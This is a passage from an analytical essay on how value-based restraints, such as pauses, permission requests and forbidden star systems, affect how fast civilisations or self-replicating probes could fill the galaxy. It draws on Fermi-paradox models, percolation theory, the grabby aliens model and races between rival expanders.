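| 500 years | None | 0.02c | 5.1 million years |
| 500 years | 100 years | 0.016c | 6.1 million years |
| 500 years | 10,000 years | 0.00095c | 105 million years |

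The extra century of observation triples the crossing time for the fast builders but adds only a fifth to it for the slow ones. Waiting on principle therefore slows builders more, relative to a self-maximiser, when their manufacturing is better. The slow builders might even avoid the delay if they could observe while collecting fuel, since they have to spend 500 years at the star anyway.

How long a restraint has to take depends on its purpose. One purpose is to stop a faulty copy from multiplying. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) discusses the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that builders could make any altered probe fail to start. Wiley thinks a simple checksum might be enough, a number that the probe computes from its instructions and that changes if they do. At a terabyte a second, a machine would read an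 exabyte of instructions in under 12 days.

Wiley also argues that filling the galaxy would not require unusually many copies. A human body's cells divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, some 100,000 times the number of stars in the galaxy, and many people never develop cancer. This comparison makes it more plausible that engineers could control copying errors without long inspections, although it understates the danger, since a cancer dies with its patient and a runaway lineage of probes could keep spreading. Inspecting a probe's judgement or searching a planet for life could take much longer than checking for copying errors.

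A requirement to ask permission from home would be the most expensive of these rules. A colony at distance r has to wait 2r/c for an answer. If the probes advance in hops of length x, the waits add up to approximately

t = r² / (xc)

For a front that crosses 100,000 light-years in 10-light-year hops, the delay comes to a billion years, or about a tenth of the galaxy's age. The expander could avoid nearly all of it by letting its probes decide for themselves or refer only unusual cases to a nearby colony.

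Longer hops also reduce the delay from pauses, because the total delay over a given distance is proportional to the number of stops. With 100-light-year hops and 40 years of building at each stop, an extra century per stop lengthens a crossing by 70 per cent instead of tripling it. An expander whose values require long pauses therefore has a strong reason to stop as seldom as it can.

### Direct launch

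Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes this almost to its limit. They designed it to reach other galaxies, but every part of it would also work within a single galaxy.

The expansion begins on Mercury, where automated machines mine the surface and turn the material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun. The collectors beam back power for more mining, which produces more collectors. On the paper's assumptions, this feedback takes the whole planet apart in 31 years and leaves a swarm that can turn a third of the Sun's output into useful energy. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns or lasers, then accelerate the probes, so the probes don't have to carry fuel to depart. Each probe coasts to its target, brakes with a rocket and lands on an asteroid or planet to start building.

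In the paper's main case, the replicator weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this figure by comparing the replicator to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. They also calculate the launch time for a 500-ton replicator, based on Freitas's design, as an upper bound.

| Braking method | Probe mass with a 30-gram replicator | Launch speed | Number of probes | Launch time | Launch time with a 500-ton replicator |
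|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tons | 0.5c | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tons | 0.8c | 1.52 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kilograms | 0.99c | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 1 kilogram | 0.99c | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them over enormous distances, so that method would not work inside a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg considered the assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of their design, and small changes to either would greatly increase the energy needed.

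The same figures give an estimate for a launch to every star in the Milky Way. The swarm would need about 82 days to send two fusion probes at 0.8c to each of 250 billion stars. The expander might have to send more than two per star, because dust is denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies. If it used only a thousandth of the swarm's output for probes and kept the rest for people at home, the launch would take about 225 years, which is negligible beside the 125,000 years a probe needs to cross the galaxy.

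With 500-ton replicators, the same launch from one star would take 3.7 million years even if it used the swarm's entire output. The expander could avoid nearly all of this delay by launching in two stages. It would first send probes to 500,000 well-spaced systems, each of which would then send probes to 500,000 more. Each round of launches would take about seven and a half years once a swarm was ready.

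Pauses would add little time to such a plan. If the expander's rules required 10,000 years of study at home before the first launch and another 10,000 at each intermediate system before the second, a crossing at 0.8c would take 145,000 years instead of 125,000. Even a requirement to ask permission would add at most one exchange of messages, since only the intermediate systems would launch anything. That exchange would take 200,000 years for a system on the far side of the galaxy.

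An expander can be very cautious and still fill the galaxy quickly if it can build probes that survive long flights. Otherwise it has to stop often, and its caution adds long delays.

*Eternity in six hours* argues that a direct route is better anyway, because zigzagging from star to star takes longer and launching at high speed requires so little energy that probes need not collect more on the way. *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that these probes spend almost the whole journey doing nothing. It argues that a better probe would gather material from the space around it and copy itself while still moving, so that its descendants would arrive across an entire galaxy at once. An inert probe has to land somewhere and send a second generation to the other stars, which takes roughly 50,000 years.

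In the post's scenario, active probes launched 10,000 years after the inert ones, at the same speed, still reach most of the target galaxy first. The travellers might also do research on the way. If they learned to go from 0.99c to 0.999c, the gain would accumulate over millions or billions of light-years. According to the post, competition for speed would probably burn a great deal of matter as rocket fuel, which would be a terrible waste.

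A commenter objected that anything the probe picks up is nearly at rest, so the probe has to accelerate it to its own speed or slow down to collect it, and both take a great deal of energy. The commenter also pointed out that detours to collect resources could easily cancel the time saved by going from 0.99c to 0.999c. That saving is about 0.9 per cent, so a route one per cent longer would be enough. The commenter accepted that the case for stopping is much better at lower speeds. Going from 0.1c to 0.2c saves 500,000 years on a 100,000-light-year journey, which leaves time for nearly 5,000 stops of a century each.

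The author replied that probes could stop rarely enough to average more than 0.9c, and expected competition to reduce the number of stops. That concession makes the two plans more alike, since both have long flights and few stops when probes are fast. Values would then have little chance to slow the front through pauses. A slow expander has better reasons to stop along the way, and its pauses would delay the front more.

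### Forbidden systems

With direct launch, a ban on settling certain systems has no effect on the rest of the expansion. If a probe finds life at its destination and leaves the system alone, the other probes can still settle theirs. In an expansion by hops, each system is also a source of probes for the next ones, so a ban on settling one system could cut off everything beyond it if there were no other route.

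Physicists study this sort of problem using percolation theory, which originally described how a fluid moves through a porous material. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, applied it to interstellar settlement. He assumed a maximum distance colonists can travel in one flight. Each new colony has a probability P of becoming a colonising civilisation and otherwise sends out nobody. If P is below a critical value, every expansion eventually stops because it is surrounded by colonies that send out nobody. If P is above that value, an expansion can continue indefinitely, leaving small empty pockets. Near the critical value, settled and empty regions can both be arbitrarily large.

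Landis placed his stars on a cubic grid, where each has six neighbours. Cartin (2014), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood*, gives the critical probability for that grid as about 0.312. The same calculation applies to forbidden systems, because a system nobody settles blocks the front in the same way as one whose settlers never launch. If the forbidden systems were scattered at random, an expander on this grid would have to rule out more than about two-thirds of all systems before its front stopped.

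Cartin replaced the grid with the actual positions of 5,481 star systems within 40 parsecs of the Sun (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years). He treated P as the cultural barrier to expansion and the maximum flight distance as the technological one. For an expander willing to settle every system it can reach, his results depend heavily on the flight distance.

| Maximum flight | Average number of neighbours | Systems in the largest connected group |
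|---|---|---|
| 2 parsecs (6.5 light-years) | 1.84 | 91 |
| 3 parsecs (9.8 light-years) | 5.83 | 2,111 |
| 4 parsecs (13 light-years) | 13.4 | 5,138 |

Doubling the range raises the share of systems the expander can reach from less than 2 per cent to about 94 per cent. These figures probably understate how well the systems connect, because astronomers have missed many faint stars in the outer part of the region.

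An expander that wanted only certain stars would need longer flights. Cartin repeated the analysis with the 2,182 single stars of orange-dwarf type or brighter. At a range of 4.2 parsecs, the Sun belonged to a group of eight such stars, while a separate group nearby had 922. At 4.3 parsecs, both were part of a single group of 1,008. Near the critical point, an extra third of a light-year of range can determine whether an expansion reaches a region.

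A general estimate is possible for stars scattered at random. It is a standard result in percolation theory that points in space form an unlimited network once each has on average about 2.7 others within range. Cartin found about six neighbours within 3 parsecs, and the number grows with the cube of the distance. If a rule leaves a share q of systems open, the probes therefore need a range of roughly

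D = 9.8 × (0.46/q)^(1/3) light-years

| Systems open to the expander | Range needed to keep going |
|---|---|
| All | 7.5 light-years |
| One in 2 | 9.5 light-years |
| One in 10 | 16 light-years |
| One in 100 | 35 light-years |
| One in 1,000 | 75 light-years |

An expander that could travel 75 light-years between stops would keep spreading even if its values ruled out 999 of every 1,000 systems. With a range of 10 light-years, it could keep spreading with about half of all systems ruled out, but not nine-tenths. If its range were just above the minimum needed to keep spreading, it would have to take winding routes, which would also slow the expansion, but detours are modest when the range is well above that minimum. *Upper limits on the probability of an interstellar civilization arising* (2015) cites an earlier result that, when every system is open, a range of about 3 parsecs (10 light-years)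 keeps the route between two systems under twice the straight-line distance.

These models assume that a reluctant colony stays reluctant, which critics find unlikely. Cartin recounts Wiley's objection that colonies might change their minds, or die out and leave their systems for others to settle, either of which could remove the empty pockets. In Hair and Hedman's three-dimensional model, colonies keep getting new chances to expand. According to Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012), most large gaps filled in over time, and the largest one left in several simulations of 250,000 years was about 30 light-years across. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* says that percolation models do not apply to self-replicating probes, since these would go to every star for its resources.

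These objections are convincing for colonies that happen not to expand, but less so for a rule that every probe carries. A rule protecting inhabited systems would keep each one closed for as long as it has life, perhaps billions of years, no matter how many chances probes had to settle it. The expander could still avoid a blockage by relaxing the rule slightly to let probes refuel from a comet at the edge of a protected system and move on. The front could then pass through without disturbing any planet.

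### The restraints compared

The effects below assume cruise speeds and building times from the calculations above, with 10-light-year hops unless the entry says otherwise.

| Restraint | Quantity affected | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spend half the launch energy on other things | Cruise speed | Falls from 0.963c to 0.905c, equivalent to eight months more at each stop |
| Spend 99 per cent of it on other things | Cruise speed | Falls to 0.23c, equivalent to 34 years more at each stop |
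| Refuse antimatter and rely on fission | Cruise speed | Falls from 0.99c to 0.5c with 31-ton probes, so a direct crossing takes twice as long; with 32-million-ton probes it falls only to 0.8c |
| Observe each system for a century before launching | Pause | Crossing takes 3 times as long if building takes 40 years, and 1.2 times as long if it takes 500 |
| Study each system for 10,000 years before launching | Pause | Crossing takes about 200 times as long if building takes 40 years, and 21 times as long if it takes 500 |
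| Ask home for permission before every launch | Pause | Adds about a billion years to a crossing |
| Study for 10,000 years before each round of a two-stage direct launch | Pause | Adds 20,000 years to a crossing |
| Use a thousandth of the Sun's captured output for a direct launch with 30-gram replicators | Launch time | Launching to every star takes 225 years instead of 82 days |
| Leave nine systems in ten alone | Available routes | Stops the front if probes can fly less than about 16 light-years, and otherwise causes detours |

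## How slow an expansion must be to leave the galaxy empty

Asking home for permission before every launch adds about a billion years to a crossing of the galaxy, more than any other restraint considered so far, but even that delay would not keep the galaxy empty. An expansion that began ten billion years ago at one edge of a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide would have reached the other edge by now unless its front moved slower than 0.00001c. That is about 3 kilometres per second, less than a fifth of Voyager 1's speed.

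Crossing the galaxy in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 hops, so each would have to last a million years for the expansion to take 10 billion. At 0.1c, the flight takes only 100 years of that, and restraint would have to account for nearly all the rest. A rule requiring 10,000 years of study at every star would provide only a hundredth of the delay needed.

The threshold speed is higher for an expander that set out more recently.

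| Time since the expansion began | Front speed needed to have crossed by now | Time per 10-light-year hop at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion years | 0.00001c | 1 million years |
| 1 billion years | 0.0001c | 100,000 years |
| 100 million years | 0.001c | 10,000 years |
| 10 million years | 0.01c | 1,000 years |

The last row uses the LessWrong rejoinder's speed of 0.01c, at which a front still fills the galaxy in about ten million years. If a civilisation on the far edge set out at a random moment in the last ten billion years, the chance that its front is still on the way is one in 1,000 at 0.01c and one in 100,000 at nearly the speed of light. The slower speed therefore makes an untouched solar system a hundred times more likely, but still very unlikely.

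Published estimates of the crossing time leave a similar margin. Hart estimated 650,000 years for ships travelling at 0.1c without pausing. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), he also considered pauses to found colonies, and set an upper limit of two million years. Ten billion years is enough for 5,000 crossings at that pace. *Eternity in six hours* gives 50 million to one billion years for relatively slow starships to settle the galaxy's disc. In the 1970s, Eric Jones simulated settlement driven by population growth and found that the front moved at 6 per cent of the ships' speed. With ships at 0.1c, the front would cross the galaxy in about 17 million years.

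### Stars that move

All these calculations treat the stars as fixed, but stars near the Sun move relative to one another at about 30 kilometres per second, ten times the threshold speed. During a million-year pause, a colony's star would carry it about 100 light-years, ten times the length of its next hop.

Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues included this motion in a model of settlement in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019). To avoid assumptions about the settlers' intentions, they made colonies follow a fixed procedure. Each colony launches probes at regular intervals towards the unsettled system they can reach soonest, and the probes have a maximum speed and range. Only a share f of systems is suitable for settlement. (The "Aurora effect" in the title refers to a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson in which settlers find a habitable planet unsuitable to live on.) In the first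 version of the model, colonies last forever.

If no suitable system is within range, a colony waits for one to drift closer. The average wait is

T = 1 / (π f ρ d² u)

where ρ is the number of star systems per cubic light-year (about 0.0023 near the Sun), d is the probe's range and u is the stars' average speed as a fraction of c. An expander that leaves nine systems in ten alone has an f of 0.1. With a range of 10 light-years, it would soon run out of targets if the stars stood still. With moving stars, it waits about 140,000 years on average for a permitted system to come within range, and its expansion continues.

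The motion of the stars also limits how long a crossing can take. The fastest stars travel at roughly 100 kilometres per second, so Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues put the longest crossing time at about 300 million years, however slow the probes are and however few systems suit them. Filling in the galaxy behind the front takes about 36 doublings, from one settled system to a hundred billion. This would be unfinished after ten billion years only if each colony launched probes less than once every 270 million years. A million-year pause between launches would therefore leave the galaxy unfilled only if the stars were fixed, and because they move, the pause might have to be 270 times as long. The galaxy could also stay unfilled if an expander with a range of 10 light-years ruled out all but about one system in 20,000.

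These figures are rough. A star's random motion doesn't take it straight across the galaxy, because the star remains in orbit around the centre. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues called their crossing time an order-of-magnitude estimate. They left out the galaxy's rotation and the stars of its outer halo, which they expected to spread colonies even faster. Their formulas for the front speeds agreed well with simulations of 10,000 systems.

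Their second version gives restraint more scope, because colonies in it eventually stop launching. The cause could be extinction, but it could also be a permanent change of culture. If each colony launches a probe every T years and stops after S years, the share of suitable systems occupied at any time settles at

X = 1 − T/S

Colonies that launched every 800,000 years and stopped after a million years would occupy only a fifth of the suitable systems. Where suitable systems happened to be concentrated, colonies would form clusters and keep resettling one another, with large empty regions between the clusters. In one simulation with a few such clusters, a system had about an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without settlers.

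Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues concluded that Earth could have gone unvisited for a long time in an inhabited galaxy, so Hart's conclusion that nobody else exists doesn't follow from his Fact A. A million years is only about a 4,500th of Earth's age, but their argument allows for earlier settlers whose traces on Earth have disappeared. It is less convincing for self-replicating probes. Most systems would suit machines that build from asteroids, and any mines they left on bodies without weather or moving crust would probably last much longer than ruins on Earth.

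### Where 0.01c matters

A speed of 0.01c severely limits expansion between galaxies. If space were not expanding, a front moving at nearly the speed of light would cover ten billion light-years in ten billion years, while a front at 0.01c would cover 100 million. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the slower front could have reached us from a volume only a millionth as large.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a typical density of one galaxy per hundred cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years). At that density, about 1.2 billion galaxies would be close enough for a fast expander to reach us, but only about 1,200 would be close enough for a slow one. If one galaxy in 10,000 launched an expansion ten billion years ago, we should expect to be within reach of about 120,000 fast expanders but only 0.12 slow ones. In the slow case,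 we would have about an 89 per cent chance of having been left alone. A limit of 0.01c could therefore explain why nobody has come from another galaxy, but not why nobody has come from our own.

The same dependence on the cube of speed holds in an expanding universe, provided that probes keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass. Kipping made a deliberately simple model of this kind. Each galaxy has a small, constant chance of starting an "infection", his neutral term for any self-spreading change that leaves a region without observers like us. The infection then spreads in all directions at a fixed speed. The share of galaxies it has reached is

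F = 1 − e^(−X)

where X is very nearly proportional to the rate of new infections multiplied by the cube of their speed.

Kipping found that if infections could start any time from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at 0.1c, half the universe would be infected by now if about one galaxy in a million had started one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Extending the cube rule to 0.01c gives about one in a thousand. If restraint held every expander to 0.01c, expansions could have begun a million times as often as at nearly the speed of light without filling more of the universe.

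The share of the universe filled also changes quickly with speed. If fronts at some speed have filled half the universe, fronts half as fast would have filled about 8 per cent, and fronts about 2.2 times as fast would have filled 99.9 per cent. Values that only halved an expander's speed could therefore make a large difference at this scale.

### What we would see

A slow expander is less likely to have arrived, but it should be easier to see on its way. From an origin at distance D, a front moving at speed v gives a warning of at most

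D(1/v − 1/c)

The table gives this warning time for an origin a billion light-years away. The last column gives the share of visible origins whose fronts have not yet reached us, which is 1 − (v/c)³. It assumes that many expansions began at the same moment, long enough ago for light to have reached us from a large region containing some of them. Both columns ignore the expansion of space.

| Front speed | Warning from a billion light-years away | Visible origins whose fronts have not arrived |
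|---|---|---|
| 0.999999c | 1,000 years | 0.0003% |
| 0.99999c | 10,000 years | 0.003% |
| 0.99c | 10 million years | 3% |
| 0.5c | 1 billion years | 87.5% |
| 0.01c | 99 billion years | 99.9999% |

The first two rows are the speeds from the LessWrong reply, which claimed that nobody looking at the night sky could tell a good expander from a less scrupulous one. Over a billion light-years, we would get 9,000 years more warning of the good one, but we would have to be living in the right few thousand years to notice, so the claim holds at this distance too. At 0.01c, the fronts of nearly all the expanders in view would still be on their way. In the example with one launch in every 10,000 galaxies, we would probably have no visitors, but about 120,000 expansions would be in view.

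Expanding civilisations would be visible only if they changed the appearance of the places they settled. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treated this change as a separate stage. He compared the civilisations to bubbles that form at random in a boiling liquid, grow and merge. In his model, a second front of engineering works, large enough to be visible across the universe, follows each front of probes after a delay.

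Olson assumed his speeds instead of estimating them. In his default scenario, probes travel at 0.5c, the works appear 100 million years after the probes pass, and one new expander appears every billion years in a cube of space about 4.6 billion light-years on a side. Expanders would then have transformed 88 per cent of the universe by today, and some of their works would have been visible from nearly every point in space for over a billion years.

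In another of his scenarios, probes travel at 0.94c and the works take 800 million years to appear. Expanders have transformed 98.8 per cent of the universe, but their works are visible from only 2.5 per cent of the rest. Because of both the speed and the delay, seeing no works would be almost no evidence that the universe is empty. Shulman's Eudaimonians race for territory and start using it only afterwards, so they would fit this scenario better than civilisations that build as they go. Their values would therefore make them harder to see without slowing them down.

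Olson also modeled rare expanders that spread at 0.5c alongside expanders that spread at 0.01c and appear 100,000 times as often. The slow ones soon became visible from almost everywhere. If slow, conspicuous expanders were common, we should probably have seen some.

### Estimating speed from an empty sky

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses this reasoning to estimate the speed of expansion. It models "grabby" civilisations, which by definition expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. The model has three parameters: the speed, the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, and the number of very improbable steps evolution must pass to produce one. If there are n of these "hard steps", the chance that a civilisation has appeared in a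 given place by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. The paper's middle estimate of n is six.

Hanson and colleagues set the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates when such civilisations begin. In their model, grabby civilisations already control, on average, between a third and a half of the universe at those dates. If they expanded slowly, we should see some of their regions, which would usually look much larger than the full Moon. If they expanded at close to the speed of light, most civilisations near enough for us to see would already have arrived, and we would not have evolved here. An empty sky is therefore much more likely if they expand fast. Hanson and colleagues found speeds below about a third of the speed of light "greatly disfavored", and concluded that grabby civilisations expand at over half the speed of light.

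That would be strong evidence against 0.01c if every assumption held. But Hanson and colleagues noted that if grabby civilisations change their regions only in subtle ways that astronomers have not learned to recognise, we cannot infer a limit on their speed from the empty sky. Astronomers could then look for long circular arcs across the sky where changed regions meet unchanged ones. An expander that valued wild places might well leave its systems looking natural, so the estimate applies much better to conspicuous expanders than to discreet ones.

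The assumed rate matters just as much. If humanity's date is not typical, and expanding civilisations are so rare that none has arisen within view, we would see nothing at any expansion speed. The estimate of how fast grabby civilisations expand assumes that there are as many as the model requires, so it cannot show that they exist. Kipping adds that other researchers have forcefully challenged the hard-steps model. The case against low speeds depends partly on that model, because low speeds are most disfavoured when there are many hard steps.

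Moore (2022), who reviewed the paper for Centauri Dreams, considered it a significant advance but found some of its assumptions questionable. A reader of the review thought that grabby behaviour was a projection of modern human habits, and asked whether there were any grabby octopuses. Another replied that Hanson and colleagues studied aliens that expand because those would end up with most of the universe, however many others did not expand, and that they made no claim about typical aliens.

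The reply is fair, but it doesn't justify a single speed for all expanding civilisations. Hanson and colleagues defended a common speed partly by arguing that competition would push everyone towards the same physical limits. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) likewise assumes that all ambitious civilisations expand at about the maximum practical speed. These models therefore assume much of what the dispute over values is about. They can be used to test whether a given common speed is consistent with an empty sky, but not whether civilisations with different values would choose the same speed.

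### The need for restraint without exceptions

The fastest expander determines when the galaxy fills, whatever the typical speed. If 999 civilisations spread at less than 3 kilometres per second and one spreads at 0.01c, the galaxy is full after ten million years. An explanation that relies on restraint therefore has to cover every civilisation that could have expanded, and every faction within each one that could have launched a probe.

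The more civilisations there are, the more likely each must be to hold back if none is to expand. If each of N civilisations independently has a probability p of holding back, the chance that all of them do is pᴺ. For a thousand civilisations, that chance is about 0.004 per cent if each has a 99 per cent chance of holding back, and 37 per cent if each has a 99.9 per cent chance. If each civilisation also had a thousand independent factions able to launch probes, each faction would need a 99.9999 per cent chance of holding back to give the same 37 per cent chance that nobody expands.

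Several writers have made this objection. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues trace it to Hart, who warned against relying on a permanent lack of interest in settling other stars. They credit Jason Wright and colleagues with naming this mistake the monocultural fallacy. Carroll-Nellenback's group also expected colonies to vary in their speeds and launch rates, so that the fastest would lead the expansion. Moore argues that aliens should be at least as diverse as life on Earth, and asks why they would all have the same motives. The objection applies to even more possible civilizations when expansion between galaxies is considered. In Kipping's model, expansions at nearly the speed of light fill half the universe if one star in 100 billion billion has launched one.

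Despite the objection, restraint may still matter when civilisations are rare. If only two or three have ever arisen in our galaxy, all of them could easily have stayed at home, but their rarity would then be the main reason the galaxy is empty.

One reply is that an early civilisation might have filled the galaxy and restrained all the others, as in Newman and Sagan's Codex Galactica. Kipping cites a 2017 argument by the astronomer Duncan Forgan that such an arrangement would be contrived, because a shared culture would have to hold across the whole galaxy even though signals cannot travel faster than light. That is a good objection to a treaty between many civilisations, but it is weaker against a single expander that arrived first and left identical guards in each system, since the guards could act without consulting home.

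But to enforce restraint, the first expander would have to spread quickly, so that its guards were in place before a second civilisation appeared. Suppose that a thousand civilisations arise at random moments over ten billion years, or one every ten million years on average. An expander that takes ten million years to fill the galaxy has only about a 37 per cent chance of finishing before the second civilisation appears. One that spreads at nearly the speed of light has about a 99 per cent chance. On this reply, the galaxy would also be full of the first expander's machines, and would look empty to us because of what the expander does with the stars, not because it reaches them slowly.

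Sagan and Newman suggested more aggressive policing, with some civilisations building probes that hunt self-replicating ones. Kipping reports that Forgan found in 2019 that such predators generally did not meaningfully reduce the number of probes. A civilisation could presumably design guards that worked better than predators left to find their own prey, but it would again have to spread them widely before the other probes multiplied.

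The calculation with pᴺ also assumes that civilisations decide independently. If they all hold back for the same reason, restraint by a thousand civilisations is no less likely than restraint by one. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, considers two such reasons. Selection on a cosmic scale might tend to wipe out species that advertise themselves and their homes. Or intelligent species might prefer to be discreet because they worry that advertising is dangerous, whether or not it is.

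Both would make silence much more common than independent choices would. Neither gives a civilisation a clear reason to expand slowly, since it could send small probes everywhere and program them to stay hidden. A self-maximiser that feared attack would have the same reason to hide as a value-constrained expander, so the silence would not be evidence of moral restraint. And if something does wipe out conspicuous species, it must be able to find and reach them, so a galaxy where that happened regularly would already have something spread through much of it.

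Economics might also provide a common cause of restraint. One reader of Centauri Dreams argued that no advanced economy would pay for one-way probes, because it would get no return on the investment. That might apply to most civilisations that trade and invest as people do, but a self-maximiser wants more copies of itself and doesn't need a financial return. A cause of restraint can explain an empty galaxy only if it also restrains self-maximisers or prevents anyone from ever creating one.

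## What a slower expander loses to rivals and to cosmic expansion

A delay far too short to leave the galaxy empty can still cost an expander most of the galaxy if somebody else is expanding too. Suppose that two civilisations a distance d apart launch probes at the same moment. One spreads at speed v and the other at a fraction k of v, and whoever reaches a star system first keeps it. The slower civilisation wins a system only if

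r(slower) < k × r(faster)

where each r is the system's distance from that civilisation's home. If space itself is not expanding, the systems that meet this condition fill a sphere of radius

R = kd / (1 − k²)

The slower civilisation's home is off-centre inside the sphere. The sphere extends kd/(1 + k) from the home towards the rival, which is less than halfway, and kd/(1 − k) in the opposite direction. The table gives the results for homes 10 light-years apart.

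| Slower civilisation's speed | Radius of its sphere | Farthest point it wins | Farthest point if the rival has to go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999c against 0.999999c | 560,000 light-years | 1.1 million light-years | Beyond the observable universe |
| 1% slower | 500 light-years | 990 light-years | 4.3 million light-years |
| 10% slower | 47 light-years | 90 light-years | 530 light-years |
| Half as fast | 6.7 light-years | 10 light-years | 14 light-years |
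| 0.01c against 0.999999c | 0.1 light-years | 0.1 light-years | 0.1 light-years |

The speeds in the first row come from the LessWrong reply. A sphere 560,000 light-years in radius is so much wider than the galaxy that its surface would be almost flat where it passed between the two homes. If both civilisations started near the middle of the galaxy, the slower one would get about 49 per cent of the disc. At 0.01c, the speed in the rejoinder, it could fill an empty galaxy, but with a fast neighbour it would keep only its own system.

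A penalty of 1 per cent is harder to judge. At the density of stars near the Sun, a sphere of 500 light-years contains about 1.2 million systems, or roughly a thousandth of one per cent of the galaxy. But this assumes that the faster civilisation's probes can fly straight past the slower one's systems to the stars behind them. Colonists who hop from star to star might have to go round, in the same way that a fast lineage has to spread sideways to cut off its slower neighbours. The slower territory then closes at a distance of

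(kd / √(1 − k²)) × exp(πk / (2√(1 − k²)))

on the side away from the rival. For a 1 per cent penalty that is 4.3 million light-years, so the slower civilisation would hold a large part of the galaxy after all. Direct launch makes small differences in speed matter much more in a contest, although it makes pauses matter much less.

All these distances are proportional to d. If the homes were 10,000 light-years apart, a civilisation that was 1 per cent slower would win a sphere with a radius of 500,000 light-years, even if its rival's probes flew straight past it.

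### Whether the universe is too small for a trillionth to matter

We can use the sphere to check Shulman's claim that the Eudaimonians, travelling a trillionth more slowly than the Locusts, would run out of galaxies to reach before the difference mattered. This check also works in an expanding universe if probes keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass and we measure distances on a map of the galaxies as they are today.

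With homes 10 light-years apart and a penalty of a trillionth, the boundary is a sphere five trillion light-years in radius. Nothing launched now can travel more than about 16.5 billion light-years on that map, so the boundary is again nearly flat across the accessible region. At close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would get 49.94 per cent of that region. They would lose about as much by launching four or five days late.

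Shulman's conclusion therefore holds for his own figure, but there is less room for error than there was in a crossing of the galaxy.

| Speed penalty | Share of the accessible universe kept by the slower civilisation |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 49.94% |
| One part in 100 billion | 49.4% |
| One part in 10 billion | 44% |
| One part in a billion | 3% |

If the Locusts lived next door and could fly past them, the Eudaimonians would lose nearly everything by carrying a payload that slowed their probes by even a billionth. Nobody can predict the performance of such probes that precisely. The argument is safer for rivals that start far apart. If their homes were a billion light-years from each other, a side that was 1 per cent slower would still have a sphere 50 billion light-years in radius, which is more than it could ever fill.

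The penalty would also disappear if both sides reached the limits that heat and dust place on cruise speed.

### Starting late

A value-constrained expander might travel as fast as its rival but spend longer deciding whether to go. If it launches T years late and both sides travel at speed v, it reaches a system first only when the system is more than vT farther from the rival's home than from its own. For very distant systems, this restricts it to a cone of directions pointing away from the rival. Its share of all directions is

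(1 − vT/d) / 2

With homes 10 light-years apart and probes travelling at nearly the speed of light, a five-year delay cuts the late starter's share from a half to a quarter. A ten-year delay leaves it with nothing, because the rival's probes have already reached its home. A late start matters less with slower probes. At 0.1c, a five-year delay would leave the late starter with 47.5 per cent, and the rival's probes would take a century to reach its home.

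Two civilisations that arose independently would probably launch millions of years apart. If the earlier one expanded at high speed, it would usually fill the galaxy before the later one launched. A head start that long can outweigh a large difference in speed. A civilisation whose probes travel at 0.99c takes about 1,000 years longer to cross the galaxy than one whose probes travel at nearly c, so it needs a head start of only about 1,000 years to reach the far side first.

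A civilisation might prefer to stay at home unless it saw another expanding. Olson's *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) examines a very similar case, in which a civilisation surveys the sky shortly before its own launch and sees another at a very early stage of expansion. Light from the other's launch takes d/c years to arrive, so T in the formula is d/c and the late starter's share becomes (1 − v/c)/2.

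| Speed of both civilisations | Share left to the one that waited to see the other |
|---|---|
| 0.3c | 35% |
| 0.6c | 20% |
| 0.9c | 5% |
| 0.99c | 0.5% |

The distance between the two civilisations cancels out, at least when it is small compared with the distance their probes can travel. Distance also matters little in Olson's calculations, which include cosmic expansion. Moving the earlier expander's starting point from just outside our supercluster to eight billion light-years away changes the later one's final volume by less than a factor of two over a wide range of speeds. In the same calculations, the later civilisation always loses a larger fraction of what it could have occupied alone when travel is faster. A policy of holding back until a hostile expander appears would therefore work tolerably at 0.3c and fail at 0.99c.

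When many civilisations of different kinds are expanding, rare fast ones can take as much territory as common slow ones. In Olson's model, as in Kipping's, the territory each kind takes depends on how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its speed. Civilisations that spread at 0.01c would have to appear 125,000 times as often as those that spread at 0.5c to take the same amount of territory.

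### Rivals from the same home

The closest rivals would be factions of one civilisation. If they start from the same place (d = 0), the slower side's sphere has zero radius, and it loses every system that both sides want. Sandberg analysed this race assuming that a claimed system stays claimed.

In the simplest case, the richer faction gets every system because it sends probes of the same mass to the same targets and uses its extra resources to make them faster. A faction that keeps half its energy for people at home has in effect made itself the poorer one. A difference in speed that would hardly matter to an expander without rivals then decides who gets each system.

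The poorer faction can respond by targeting fewer stars. Suppose its rival has twice as much launch energy and sends probes to every star at 0.963c. If the poorer faction targets only a quarter of the stars, it can give each probe twice the energy of a rival probe and send it at 0.988c. It then wins those stars, unless the rival learns which ones it chose and puts more energy into the same targets. Sandberg concluded that secrecy and randomly chosen targets would matter a great deal. An expander committed to announcing its plans would give up this advantage.

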